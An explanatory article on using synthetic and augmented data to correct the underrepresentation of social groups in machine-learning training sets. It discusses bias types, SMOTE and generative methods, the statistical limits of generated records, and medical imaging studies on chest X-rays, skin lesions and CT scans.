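# Using synthetic data to correct the underrepresentation of social groups in AI training data

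## What is missing from the data, and what generated records can add

Machine-learning models learn from records such as photographs, medical files, loan applications and written text. If a training set holds few records of some social group, or poor ones, a model trained on it tends to make more mistakes about that group's members. One response is to fill the gap with synthetic data, which are records that a model or procedure produces rather than records of real people or events. Adding such records, or altered copies of real ones, to a real training set is called augmentation. Supporters see it as a cheap way to build models that work for everyone. Critics doubt that a generator can supply facts about people whom nobody recorded.

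Wheelchair users are a clear example of an underrepresented group. Pose-estimation software finds the people in an image and marks where their joints are, and developers use it in health care, animation and self-driving cars. In *WheelPose*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested a popular pose-estimation model, Detectron2, on 2,464 real images of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos. The model scored 35 on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding each person and drawing a tight box around them. In some images it placed a person's shins on their hand or on the wheel of the chair, and it missed a wheelchair dancer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. They cite a survey of 704 open datasets of human movement that found none with disabled people doing sport, making art or carrying out everyday tasks.

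The team then rendered pictures of wheelchair users in Unity, a video-game engine, trained the model further on about 65,000 of them, and tested it on the same real images. The score rose from 35 to 69. For comparison, they also trained it on about 65,000 rendered pictures of able-bodied people, and the score fell to 31. The number of added pictures therefore does not explain the gain. The wheelchair pictures contained something the original photographs lacked. With any augmentation, it is worth asking what the new data adds and where that addition came from.

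### Three different gaps

Data can fail a group by including too few examples of it, but other flaws in the data can look much the same from the outside. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two engineers. One is building a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women until the numbers of women and men are equal, and the detector gets better on women. Her colleague has a dataset of job candidates rated by human assessors, and his model rarely predicts that a woman will be suitable. He also collects many more women's files, but the model does not improve, because the assessors' ratings favoured men and the new files have ratings with the same bias.

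Suresh and Guttag explain the difference by splitting data collection into two steps. The first is sampling people from a population, and the second is measuring each person to produce a row of features and a recorded outcome. The smile detector's fault was in the sampling ("representation bias"), while the hiring model's was in the measuring ("measurement bias"). A fault in the recorded outcome that differs between groups is called label bias. Sampling more people doesn't correct a measurement fault, because they are measured in the same faulty way. With enough records, a model can average out random noise that affects everybody equally, but an error biased against one group remains however many records the developer adds. Suresh and Guttag's examples of measurement bias include police data, where "arrested" stands in for "committed a crime" although police patrol some neighbourhoods far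 more heavily, and factory workers whose supervisors watch them more closely and therefore record more of their errors.

A dataset can also be complete and correctly measured but still bad to learn from because the situation it describes is unjust. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image collection in which 5% of the chief executives are women would reflect that year accurately, but an image search that reproduced that share would also reinforce a stereotype. Adding generated images of women executives would make the collection less accurate about 2018 and perhaps better for its purpose. Deciding whether to add them requires a value judgement as well as statistics. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes that judgement in its definition, under which historical bias exists where a variable depends on a sensitive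 attribute (a recorded trait such as sex, race or age) but in principle should not. Someone who thinks the recorded differences are legitimate will therefore see no bias in the same data.

Real datasets often have several of these faults together. Hospitals may hold data on a condition only for patients whom a doctor thought ill enough to screen, which is a sampling fault. Doctors also miss or misdiagnose conditions more often in women when the main symptom is pain that the patient reports, which is a measuring fault. A generator that learns from these records and adds more records of women will also add more missed diagnoses. Nobody can tell which faults are present from the table alone, without knowing how patients came to be included, who filled in each field, and what information they based it on.

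### Underrepresented by what standard?

A group is underrepresented when it has fewer or lower-quality records than a chosen standard requires, so the term is meaningful only once someone names that standard.

The most familiar standard for representative data is share of the population. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines a sample as representative if it contains key characteristics in roughly the same proportions as the population. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) calls such a sample a "miniature" and contrasts it with "coverage", which requires only that every relevant part of the population appear, in any proportion. Another standard is equal numbers. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) credits the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji with the term "user-representative" for datasets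 that include each subgroup of users equally, even if that means oversampling the small ones. The practical aim of equal numbers is usually to have enough records of each group for the model to work reliably on it.

These standards require very different numbers of records. If a group makes up 2% of a population, a training set of 10,000 records needs 200 from the group to match its population share, or 5,000 to represent it equally when there are only two groups. The number needed for reliable performance depends on the task and on how varied the group is, and the developer has to find it by experiment. Just measuring an error rate of around 10% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 records from the group. A training set with 200 can therefore match the population's proportions exactly and still have far too few. Suresh and Guttag make the same point about a 5% minority,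 for whom a model trained on a flawless random sample will probably still be less robust.

The standards also pull against each other. A developer who adds records of small groups to get coverage ends up with a dataset whose averages no longer match the population's. The population-share standard has a difficulty of its own, which the *White Paper* states bluntly: if nobody knows how the population is distributed, nobody can show that a sample represents it. For many small groups that is the normal situation. (Which standard is the just one is a separate argument.)

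The number of images of a group can also be a misleading measure of how well a dataset represents it. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, published more than 28,000 annotated images of pedestrians with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, because existing outdoor datasets had hardly any. The images are camera recordings, not synthetic data, but the people in them are graduate students who do not otherwise use mobility aids. They acted out scenes in one university parking lot on one day, sharing three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. A model may well learn from the dataset what a wheelchair looks like from a lamppost, but the images mostly don't show how an experienced user sits, turns or handles a kerb.

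### How developers make the records

The simplest method is random oversampling, which copies the small group's records until there are as many as the developer wants. For most learning methods, this has much the same effect as reweighting, which makes each of the group's existing records count for more.

Interpolation goes one step further and makes records that lie between existing ones. The standard version is SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, from 2002. It picks a record from the small class at random, finds that record's nearest neighbours within the class (five by default), picks one of them, and creates a new record at a random point on the straight line between the two. If one person is 40 and earns 30,000 and a neighbour is 50 and earns 20,000, a point three tenths of the way along gives a person of 43 who earns 27,000. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024),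 in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, worked out what this does mathematically. As the class grows and the number of neighbours stays at five, the new records bunch up around the originals, so that in the limit SMOTE practically copies them. It can never produce a record outside the region that the originals span, and near the edge of that region it produces very few. If the "class" is a social group, its least typical members get the least help. (SMOTE's inventors had rare outcomes in mind, such as fraud. A rare outcome and a small social group are different things, and balancing one can leave the other as lopsided as before.)

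Attribute swapping takes a real record and changes only the part that marks the group, for example by turning "he" into "she" throughout a sentence while keeping the label. A program can do this with a word list. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) instead uses a language model to write the altered versions, so that they vary more and read better.

A conditional generator learns what records look like for a given group and then produces new ones on request. In *Synthcity*, a paper describing their open-source software package, Qian, Cebere and van der Schaar (2023) write this as learning P(X|G), the distribution of records X given group label G. Several kinds of model can do this. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other, one to make records and the other to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion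 model learns to remove noise from images and can then generate a picture from pure noise. A language model generates text from a prompt. Some developers train the generator on their own dataset, while others use an existing one. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026), for instance, starts from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model already trained on general images, to fill sparse parts of a dataset with images that look similar to the originals.

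Procedural rendering builds a scene from parts, as a video game does, so the developer knows exactly where every object is. Huang and colleagues took 100 movement sequences from a motion-capture dataset and generated 100 more with a text-to-motion model. They fixed each figure's legs to a wheelchair model, added small random rotations at the leg joints, and varied the lighting, camera angle, background and body. This method depends on a few hand-written assumptions about how people sit and move in wheelchairs.

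### Two meanings of "context-aware"

Many papers call their augmentation "context-aware", and most use the term in a technical sense, to mean that the new material should fit its surroundings. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, covers methods that paste objects into places where they could plausibly be. *Multiclass Semantic Segmentation of Wildland Fire Images* (2026) checks the mix of ash and vegetation in the neighbouring pixels before pasting in a patch of fire. With text, the context can be a person's situation. *VISHC at PsyDefDetect* (2026) describes a system for recognising psychological defence mechanisms in dialogue. Its builders prompt a language model with a specific source of stress, such as a job loss or a social rejection, so that the defensive remark it writes is a response to that stress.

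In its wider, social sense, context-aware augmentation takes account of the circumstances of the people depicted, the intended use and the cause of the gap, as well as the number of records. This is the sense that matters for social groups, but it is much rarer in practice. *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 conference papers on generating synthetic text. About half used the word "diverse" or "diversity", and eight dealt with problems of non-dominant groups. Only one started from the needs of particular users, who were online shoppers in regions with low English proficiency. They often misspelled their search queries and got poor results. The rest treated diversity as variation in a general problem, for example by adding a language without looking into what its speakers wanted to do.

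The wheelchair pictures show how much the two meanings can differ. The technical sense is met if the person sits in the chair and the chair stands on the floor. In the social sense, a developer would also want to know who is still missing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the rendering pipeline assumes a person with all four limbs, so it leaves out wheelchair users with amputations. The developer would also ask why the recordings were missing. Part of the answer is that wheelchair users may not be able to get around a motion-capture rig easily, a problem that an accessible studio could address without synthetic data.

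### A test for augmentation

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, set out what it would mean for augmentation to work. Their test has these parts:

- **Base data**, S_base: the real records the developer already holds, a sample from some distribution P. Training on them alone gives a model with parameters θ_base.
- **Augmentation source**, S_aug: whatever the generator draws on. It may be the base data again, another institution's dataset, expert knowledge such as a causal model, or a ready-made generative model.
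- **Synthetic records**, a sample from a generator built on S_aug. Training on these together with the base data gives θ_aug.
- **Target distribution**, Q: the population and conditions in which people will use the trained model.
- **Error**, L_Q(θ): how wrong the model with parameters θ is, on average, for a record from Q.

Augmentation succeeds if

L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base).

The condition is met when a model trained with the extra records makes fewer or smaller mistakes on the people it is for than one trained without them. The synthetic records don't have to look real, and the groups don't have to be equal in number. That seems right. When Huang and colleagues placed their rendered figures in front of real photographs, the model scored 64 at finding people, compared with 69 when the same figures had plain textures behind them.

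L_Q is an average, so it can improve even when results get worse for the small group the augmentation was meant to help. Suppose wheelchair users make up 2% of Q and the error is 10% for everybody. An augmentation that raises the error to 20% for wheelchair users and lowers it to 9.5% for everyone else lowers the average to 9.7%, so it passes. A developer who cares about the group has to calculate that group's error separately. The fairness gap, the difference in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups on a named measure, is also worth reporting, but not by itself, because it also shrinks when performance falls for the best-served group.

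Kulynych and colleagues classify augmentation by where the generator gets its information. In bootstrapped augmentation, the generator has learned only from the training set it is meant to improve, while in external augmentation it draws on information from outside that set. This distinction explains much of the disagreement about synthetic data and underrepresented groups.

### Ten thousand records out of one hundred

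Suppose that 20% of a group has some condition, and a developer has 100 real records from the group. The share of positive cases in those records will typically differ from the true rate by about four percentage points, which is the standard error, √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04. If the developer fits a generator to the 100 records, draws 10,000 synthetic ones and applies the same formula to them, the result is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000) = 0.004, so the estimate appears to be ten times as precise.

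Generated records can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the true rate of positive cases is 20%, but 26 of the 100 real records are positive by ordinary chance. A generator trained only on these records reproduces a rate of about 26%, so about 2,600 of its 10,000 records will be positive. The usual 95% interval calculated from the generated records runs from roughly 25% to 27%, which excludes the true rate. The interval from the original 100 records runs from about 17% to 35%, which is wider but includes the true rate.

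The real standard error is easy to work out, because two separate errors add up. The 100 records scatter around the truth with a variance of 0.0016, and the synthetic records scatter around the 100 with a variance of 0.000016. The sum is 0.001616, and its square root is 0.0402. Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, give the general rule, which they take from earlier work and derive formally. For n real and m synthetic records,

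true standard error = naive standard error × √(1 + m/n).

Here that is 0.004 × √101, which again comes to 0.040. Mixing the 100 real records back in with the synthetic ones does not help. If many developers repeated the exercise with fresh samples, their "95%" intervals would contain the true rate only about 15% of the time. The rule is a minimum that holds for simple, well-specified generators. In simulations by Decruyenaere and colleagues, deep generative models such as GANs added error that the correction did not account for.

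Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove the point in general. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of data can pin down an unknown quantity θ (here, the true rate). The probability of seeing both the real records X and the synthetic records S is the probability of X given θ, multiplied by the probability of S given X. The second factor does not contain θ, because the generator used only X, so it drops out when a statistician compares candidate values of θ. Hence I_X,S(θ) = I_X(θ), which means that the real and synthetic records together hold as much information about θ as the real records alone. Somebody who receives only the synthetic records has at most that amount and may have much less. Dale and colleagues compare this to the bootstrap, a technique in which statisticians resample their own data to estimate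 how uncertain their results are. Resampling more often does not reduce that uncertainty.

### What more weight can do

It would be a mistake to conclude that bootstrapped augmentation is useless. The proof concerns what the data can reveal about an unknown quantity. A trained model may make poor use of what its data already contain, and here extra weight on a small group can change the result. Imagine 900 records from a majority and 100 from a minority, and a learning method that will settle on one of two rules:

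| | Error, majority | Error, minority | Average over all 1,000 records | Average with equal weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Rule B | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 10% |

Ordinary training selects Rule A because the majority supplies nine records in ten. If the developer weights the groups equally, or copies each minority record nine times, training selects Rule B. The fairness gap then falls from 25 points to 4, while the majority's error rises from 5% to 8%. Neither method adds information about the minority, because the 100 minority records already showed that Rule B suited the group better. Both methods only give those records enough weight to change which rule is selected.

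Weights can also correct an average when the mix of groups is wrong for the target. If the minority's true rate is still 20% and the majority's is 40%, the 1,000 records together give an estimate of about 38%. For a model meant for a place where the two groups are equally large, the right figure is 30%, which weighting the groups equally gives. The uncertainty rises slightly, from about 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points, because the estimate now depends more on the 100 minority records. The uncertainty about the minority's own rate is still four points. Dale and colleagues treat reweighting as a respectable special case of synthetic data because the analyst knows in advance what justifies the particular change. Here that is knowledge of the target mix, which came from outside the sample.

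Smoothing is the other possible benefit, and the optimists' strongest argument. Interpolated or generated records can stop a model from memorising the quirks of a few examples. In *Beyond Privacy*, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023) argue that a generative model could in theory describe the true distribution perfectly, which SMOTE cannot, and they cite studies in which generated records improved predictions, especially on small subgroups. They concede that the developer trades quality for quantity. Their theoretical point is correct but doesn't help much with 100 records, because a generator flexible enough to describe any distribution can also overfit a small sample. Kulynych and colleagues name *Beyond Privacy* among the papers that likely overstate what smoothing can do when the base data do not cover the target. They point to studies in which bootstrapped generators did about as well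 as plain oversampling and SMOTE, or modestly better.

Sakho and colleagues compared rebalancing methods, including deep generators and diffusion models, on 13 tabular datasets. On most of them, leaving the data unchanged was competitive. One of their own modifications of SMOTE looked promising only when they made the imbalance much more extreme. The imbalances were in outcomes rather than social groups, so the results don't transfer directly. Still, a developer who has only the original table would do well to try weighting the existing records first, and to have a reason before moving on to something more elaborate.

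### What an outside source can add

The proof does not cover synthetic records generated with an external source, because they depend on something other than the base data. According to Kulynych and colleagues, such records can help only if the source holds information about Q that the base data lack. A second hospital's files may hold such information if its patients resemble the people the model will serve. A ready-made image generator may also hold it if its training pictures showed the group in realistic settings. If those pictures were mostly stereotypes, the generator reproduces them, and Kulynych and colleagues cite a warning from other researchers that such records can become "caricatures" of minority groups. The most encouraging results so far, in medical diagnosis, came from diffusion models that were trained on unlabelled images from the places where the diagnostic model would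 later be used.

A developer's own knowledge also counts as an external source. Dale and colleagues give the example of a coin-toss recorder that loses every second head. Someone who knows about the loss can repair the data by adding heads. Without that knowledge, they would have only a list with strangely few heads. Similarly, if a clinic is known to have lost half its files from one district, duplicating the surviving files restores the mix, as long as the loss was random.

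The line between bootstrapped and external is blurry, because a developer can add knowledge through the way they alter existing records. *ContextShift* (2026) reports an experiment on object detectors that miss things in unfamiliar surroundings. Training with images from the same dataset, manipulated to separate objects from their usual backgrounds, improved detection on 990 held-out images, both ordinary and manipulated. No new photographs were added, so the gain must come from the manipulation, which works because the developer knows that a chair is still a chair in front of a different wall. SMOTE relies on a similar assumption, that a person halfway between two real members of a class could also be a member. This is reasonable for some measurements but may well be false for people whose traits come in particular combinations.

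Huang and colleagues' pictures clearly belong on the external side, because the motion data, the model of the wheelchair and the rule that the legs stay with the chair all came from outside the photographs used to train the original model. The 65,000 pictures of able-bodied people lacked this information.

### Why the check needs real records

These considerations can suggest whether augmentation will succeed, but to find out, a developer has to estimate L_Q. The only general way is to run the model on real records from the target distribution and average the errors. A developer who had many such records would have had little need for augmentation. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. They describe a hospital that augments its limited dataset, sees its model improve in internal tests, and then deploys the model in another clinic with different patients. The internal tests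 measured error on P, the hospital's own patients, so the hospital would not know if augmentation had no benefit or even increased error on Q, the clinic's patients.

Testing breaks the circle in practice because it takes fewer records than training, hundreds rather than thousands according to Kulynych and colleagues. A group too small to train on may still be large enough to test on, if someone collects records for that purpose. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, for automated vehicles that need to recognise what kind of wheelchair a passenger uses. They gathered 467 real images solely for evaluation, 273 for validation and 194 for the final test. Models that did well on the clean images did worse under strong blur. With 194 independent images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about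 three percentage points, and it is probably larger here because many of the images come from the same capture session. A test of this size would detect a very poor model but could not show which of two decent models is better.

When the goal is an estimate, such as the rate of a condition in a group, the result cannot be checked against the true rate because no record of it exists. Some methods combine a small real sample with a model's predictions and correct for the predictions' bias. Kulynych and colleagues recommend these methods, but the methods cover only certain kinds of estimate, and most of them fill in missing values for real people and do not work with wholly synthetic records.

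Huang and colleagues tested their retrained model on 2,464 real images. They had also used these images to choose among versions of their synthetic data, which inflates the final score a little, but every version they tried scored at least 64, compared with 35 for the original model. On the same images, the retrained model found ankles far more often than the original did, but found hips about 19% less often, apparently because the wheelchair hides them. Rendering software can label a hip's position even when the hip is hidden, so a test on more rendered pictures might never have revealed the problem.

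## Medical images: the strongest evidence that it can work

Developers usually use images from a few hospitals to train software that reads X-rays or skin photographs. The software is often less accurate at other hospitals, and for kinds of patients the original hospitals rarely saw. More images would help, but specialists have to label them, and some conditions are rare everywhere. So far, synthetic data has worked better in medical imaging than in other fields.

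Researchers still compare their results with those in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), by Ktena, Wiles and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, so the paper's numbers are dated, but researchers still use its method and assumptions.

### Three steps and three kinds of image

Ktena and colleagues first trained a diffusion model on labelled images from one source, together with any unlabelled images they had. The model learned to produce an image for a given diagnosis and, in some versions, a given attribute such as the patient's sex or the hospital. They then generated many images, choosing how many of each kind they wanted, and trained a classifier, the program that makes the diagnosis, on a mixture of real and generated images. They chose the proportions by trial on a validation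 set, settling on 50% generated images for tissue slides, 75% for skin and 100% for chest X-rays.

The tissue slides showed lymph nodes from five hospitals, and the classifier detected whether a small patch contained breast cancer. The groups here were the hospitals, which stain their slides differently. The best classifier's training data included generated images with randomly changed colours. On a hospital absent from the training data, it was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than a classifier trained without any augmentation, but only 3.2% more accurate than one that used colour changes alone. Most of the gain therefore came from the colour changes, an older technique. Generated images made more difference when labels were scarce. With ten or fewer labelled patches from two of the three training hospitals, a classifier trained with generated images did as well at those hospitals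 as one trained without them on 1,000.

For chest X-rays, the team trained on 201,055 images from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford's hospital, and tested on 17,723 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and more from Stanford. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the NIH images, a classifier trained only on generated X-rays had an average AUC 5.2% higher than the baseline's, and the difference between men and women was 44.6% smaller. On the Stanford images, the gap between racial groups also shrank by 31.7% (the NIH images have no race labels).

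Surprisingly, this generator took only the diagnosis as input, not sex or race, and was trained on no images from outside Stanford. This was nearly bootstrapped augmentation, except that the generator's training data also included some X-rays with uncertain labels that the classifier's did not. Such a generator cannot add much information about patients. Ktena and colleagues think of the augmentation as a form of regularisation, or smoothing. In an analysis of their skin images, they suggest that generated pictures are unusually typical examples of a disease, which leads the classifier to rely less on features such as the marks of a particular hospital. The same effect may explain why the gap between men and women shrank in the X-ray results, even though no one set out to generate extra images of women.

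The skin experiment is closer to what people usually mean by filling a gap. The labelled photographs came from patients in Hawaii and California and covered 27 conditions, including three cancers that the team treated as high-risk. The team also trained the generator on unlabelled photographs from Australia and Colombia. They then deliberately cut the training set to at most 100 records from men and specified which sex the generator should depict. Compared with the baseline, the classifier's sensitivity (the share of high-risk cases it caught) rose by 27.3% on American patients and by 63.5% on the Australian images, where the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. This was external augmentation, since the generator had been trained on the Australian photographs.

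These are large gains, but the shortage was artificial. If the team removed men's records more or less at random, the remaining 100 were typical of the full set. In a real clinic, the few patients from an underrepresented group may be there because they were unusually ill or unusually well connected. Dermatology software is also known to do worse on dark skin, but the team could test fairness across skin tones only on American patients, because the Australian and Colombian images had no skin-tone labels. In that test, the generated images matched or improved on the baseline.

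### Equal numbers of each group, at the same prevalence

In the second step, researchers decide how many images of each kind to draw. Ktena and colleagues drew every value of the attribute equally often and kept the overall frequency of each diagnosis the same as in the real data. They acknowledge that they assume equal representation is fair.

Suppose 1,000 real X-rays come from 600 men, 10% of whom have some condition, and 400 women, 5% of whom have it. That makes 80 cases, or 8%. A generated set of 1,000 drawn by the rule has 500 men and 500 women, and about 8% of each have the condition. This keeps the overall prevalence the same but removes the difference between men and women.

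A developer may want that if doctors missed many of the women's cases, or if the classifier was relying on signs of sex instead of signs of disease in the lungs. But if the condition really is twice as common in men, training on the generated set makes the classifier underestimate the risk for men and overestimate it for women. AUC calculated within each group would not reveal this error, because it measures only how well the classifier ranks patients, not whether its probabilities are right.

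The mathematical argument for the method also assumes that images of a given group with a given diagnosis look the same in the training data as in the fair population the developer is aiming for. This assumption fails if a hospital saw only severe cases from one group, and generating more images of that group then produces more severe cases. Some facts relevant to a diagnosis also don't appear in the image. Ktena and colleagues give the example of dermatitis, where the likely diagnosis may differ between somebody who lives in communal housing and somebody wealthy. Sampling by sex or skin tone doesn't correct this problem or label bias, which a later section discusses.

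### A generator that takes age, sex and race as instructions

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, built a chest X-ray generator called RoentGen-v2. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 68,000 X-rays from MIMIC, a collection from a Boston hospital. Each X-ray came with the radiologist's written summary and the patient's age, sex and race or ethnicity. For every summary in the training set, they then generated eight versions of the patient, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Separate classifiers checked each image, and the team discarded those that still had the wrong apparent age, sex or race after several attempts. That left 565,154 images.

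They compared four ways of training a diagnostic classifier. Two used only real or only generated images, and a third mixed them. The fourth was pretraining followed by fine-tuning: the classifier learned first from the generated images alone, and then continued on the real ones. Moroianu and colleagues tested all four on the Boston hospital's own patients and on four outside collections, with these AUCs:

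| Test set | Real only | Generated only | Mixed | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (same hospital) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing made no difference on two of the five test sets, including the home hospital's. Pretraining did best on all five, though it barely beat mixing on CheXpert. Pretraining also improved results for seven of the eight combinations of sex and race on MIMIC and all eight on CheXpert, and for all eight combinations of sex and age on each of the four collections where the team could check.

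Even so, the fairness gap between combinations of sex and race on MIMIC was 0.149 both before and after. A gap stays the same when performance rises equally for the groups at both ends of it. The 95% interval around the second figure runs from 0.105 to 0.193, so the true gap may have risen or fallen a little. On CheXpert, the gap fell from 0.051 to 0.038. The gap between combinations of sex and age fell on three collections and rose on PadChest, from 0.295 to 0.315.

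The team also measured underdiagnosis, which happens when the classifier reports "no finding" for a patient who has one. All the gaps between groups shrank, by 19.3% on average. For sex and race on MIMIC, the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of missed disease fell from 26 to 21 percentage points. A developer could therefore describe the same classifier, tested on the same patients, as fairer or no fairer, depending on the measure. Missed diagnoses seem more important in a hospital because they leave people untreated.

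Asian women were the only combination that did not clearly improve on MIMIC. The generator had learned from 2,452 real X-rays of Asian patients, compared with 45,102 of white patients, and its images of Asian patients failed the race check most often. The "balanced" set therefore contains about 98,000 images of Asian patients and about 156,000 of each other group. The generator may have had too little to learn from, but the test set may also be too small to show a modest improvement. If it has the same mix as the training set, it includes only about 280 X-rays of Asian patients, men and women combined.

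The quality checks suggest that generated patients are slightly more typical of their group than real ones. A classifier recognised the intended sex in 100% of a sample of generated X-rays and the intended race in 98%. On real X-rays, it identified sex correctly 97% of the time and race 95%. Discarding the generated images that fail the check makes the remaining set even more typical.

### Pretraining compared with mixing

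Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, compared 22 ways of training a classifier to recognise COVID-19 in slices of chest CT scans. They generated 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, five age groups and diagnosis, and varied how many real slices they added and when. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, in each of ten groups defined by sex and age. Some of the main results were:

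| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 500 real and 40,000 generated, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 generated, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 generated, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Adding generated slices helped when there were plenty of real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that it did harm when there were only 500, but their comparison does not quite support this. They compared the resulting score of 0.70 with the better score from training on all 58,499 real slices. A developer with only 500 real slices would otherwise train a classifier on those alone, and none of the 22 classifiers was trained that way.

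The second and fourth rows use almost the same data, so comparing them shows that the order matters. In the mixture, generated slices outnumber real ones 80 to 1 throughout training, and any consistent oddity in them outweighs the evidence from the real slices. In the two-stage version, the real slices come last and can correct what the classifier has learned. Giving the 500 real slices more weight in the mixture might have had some of the same effect. Ktena and colleagues tuned the ratio of real to generated images, while here it followed from the number of slices.

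Ibrahim and colleagues describe the last row as 100-fold data efficiency, because 585 real slices gave better results than 58,499. But that count leaves out another 62,829 real slices from 644 patients, labelled with sex, age group and diagnosis, which they had used to tune the generator. In total, the procedure used 63,414 real slices, about 8% more than the baseline. The study does not include the natural comparison, a classifier trained on both sets of real slices. The claim makes better sense for a second hospital that has only a few hundred labelled slices of its own and downloads the finished generator, which is public. The study did not test that case, because all its data came from a single public collection.

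The test data also seems not to have been properly separated from the data used to tune the generator. According to the team's description, the 62,829 slices they used to tune it were also the held-out portion in the training comparisons. If so, the generator was tuned on images from the test patients, which gave classifiers trained on its output an advantage over those trained only on real slices. This problem is less likely to explain the benefit of pretraining over mixing, because both used the same generated slices, and Moroianu and colleagues also found that benefit.

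The generator controlled age poorly. When the team ran separate classifiers on its output, they recovered the requested sex about 85% of the time but the requested age group only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So although the team requested a balanced set of 40,000 slices, the images themselves may not be balanced. The age classifier may be partly at fault, since age could be hard to judge from one slice of a lung.

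Either way, it is hard to attribute the improvement in the worst group to a better spread of ages, because the generated set also balanced diagnoses, with half the slices in every cell showing COVID-19 and half normal. Pretraining on this set gave an MCC about 0.12 higher than pretraining on a generated set that copied the real data's proportions. The design does not show how much of that difference came from balancing people and how much from balancing diagnoses.

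### Generated patients as a test set

A hospital's test set may contain fewer than 200 slices from women under 20, too few to distinguish a biased classifier from an unlucky sample. Ibrahim and colleagues tried testing on generated slices instead. They estimated how well classifiers trained on real data performed for each group, using three test sets: 71,037 real slices, whose results they treated as the truth; 16,761 real slices, about what a hospital might have; and 71,037 generated slices.

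For the seven groups that the team could rank, the generated slices gave exactly the same order as the large real set. The small real set's ranking agreed much less well, with a rank correlation of 0.61. In groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, MCC estimates from the generated slices were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.183 for the small real set. In larger groups, the small real set was more accurate, with an average error of 0.070 compared with 0.178 for the generated slices.

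That would be very useful if it held up elsewhere, but the comparison favored the generator. Both real test sets came from a pool of 87,798 slices, and the generator was trained on 62,829 of them. Its training data therefore included most of the "truth" it was supposed to predict. That data also contained nearly four times as many slices as the small test set, so a hospital with only the small test set could not have built this generator.

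*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports similar agreement between generated and real test sets. CompDiff's largest error for any subgroup was 0.075, compared with 0.128 and 0.135 for two alternatives. The generated sets also gave more precise estimates for rare combinations of traits, but the extra precision may not be real. All of these results come from a single classifier. For now, it seems reasonable to use a generated test set to decide which groups to examine first, but the results need to be confirmed with real patients.

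### Balancing sex can change the gap for age

A patient's traits are connected. Older people more often have pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and the fluid compresses the lungs. If a developer asks for the same patient without the fluid, the generator has to do something about the lungs, and possibly about the age. A separate team at Oxford, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared three ways of handling this:

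- **Deterministic** generation changes the fluid and leaves every other recorded trait as it was.
- **Undirected** generation changes the fluid and then picks other traits that usually go with the new value. A patient without fluid tends to become younger.
- **Causal** generation follows arrows from causes to effects, which the developer has to supply. Removing the fluid makes the lungs larger, but it doesn't change the patient's age.

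The team selected X-rays from CheXpert so that most of the women had fluid and most of the men did not. A classifier trained on these partly learns to recognise women. They then generated X-rays with the opposite pattern, added them to restore the balance between the sexes, and tested the new classifiers on MIMIC. With newly generated patients, the results were:

| Augmentation | AUC | Gap between sexes | Gap between age groups |
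|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| Deterministic | 0.892 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| Undirected | 0.890 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| Causal | 0.892 | 0.020 | 0.052 |

All three methods did about equally well on sex, the trait they were meant to balance, but they differed on age, which nobody had tried to change. Undirected generation narrowed the age gap least because it kept pairing healthy lungs with young patients and fluid with old ones, which strengthened a link the classifier could use as a shortcut. Edited copies of real X-rays gave the same pattern. A developer who balanced sex and then checked only the gap between the sexes would see no reason to prefer one method to another.

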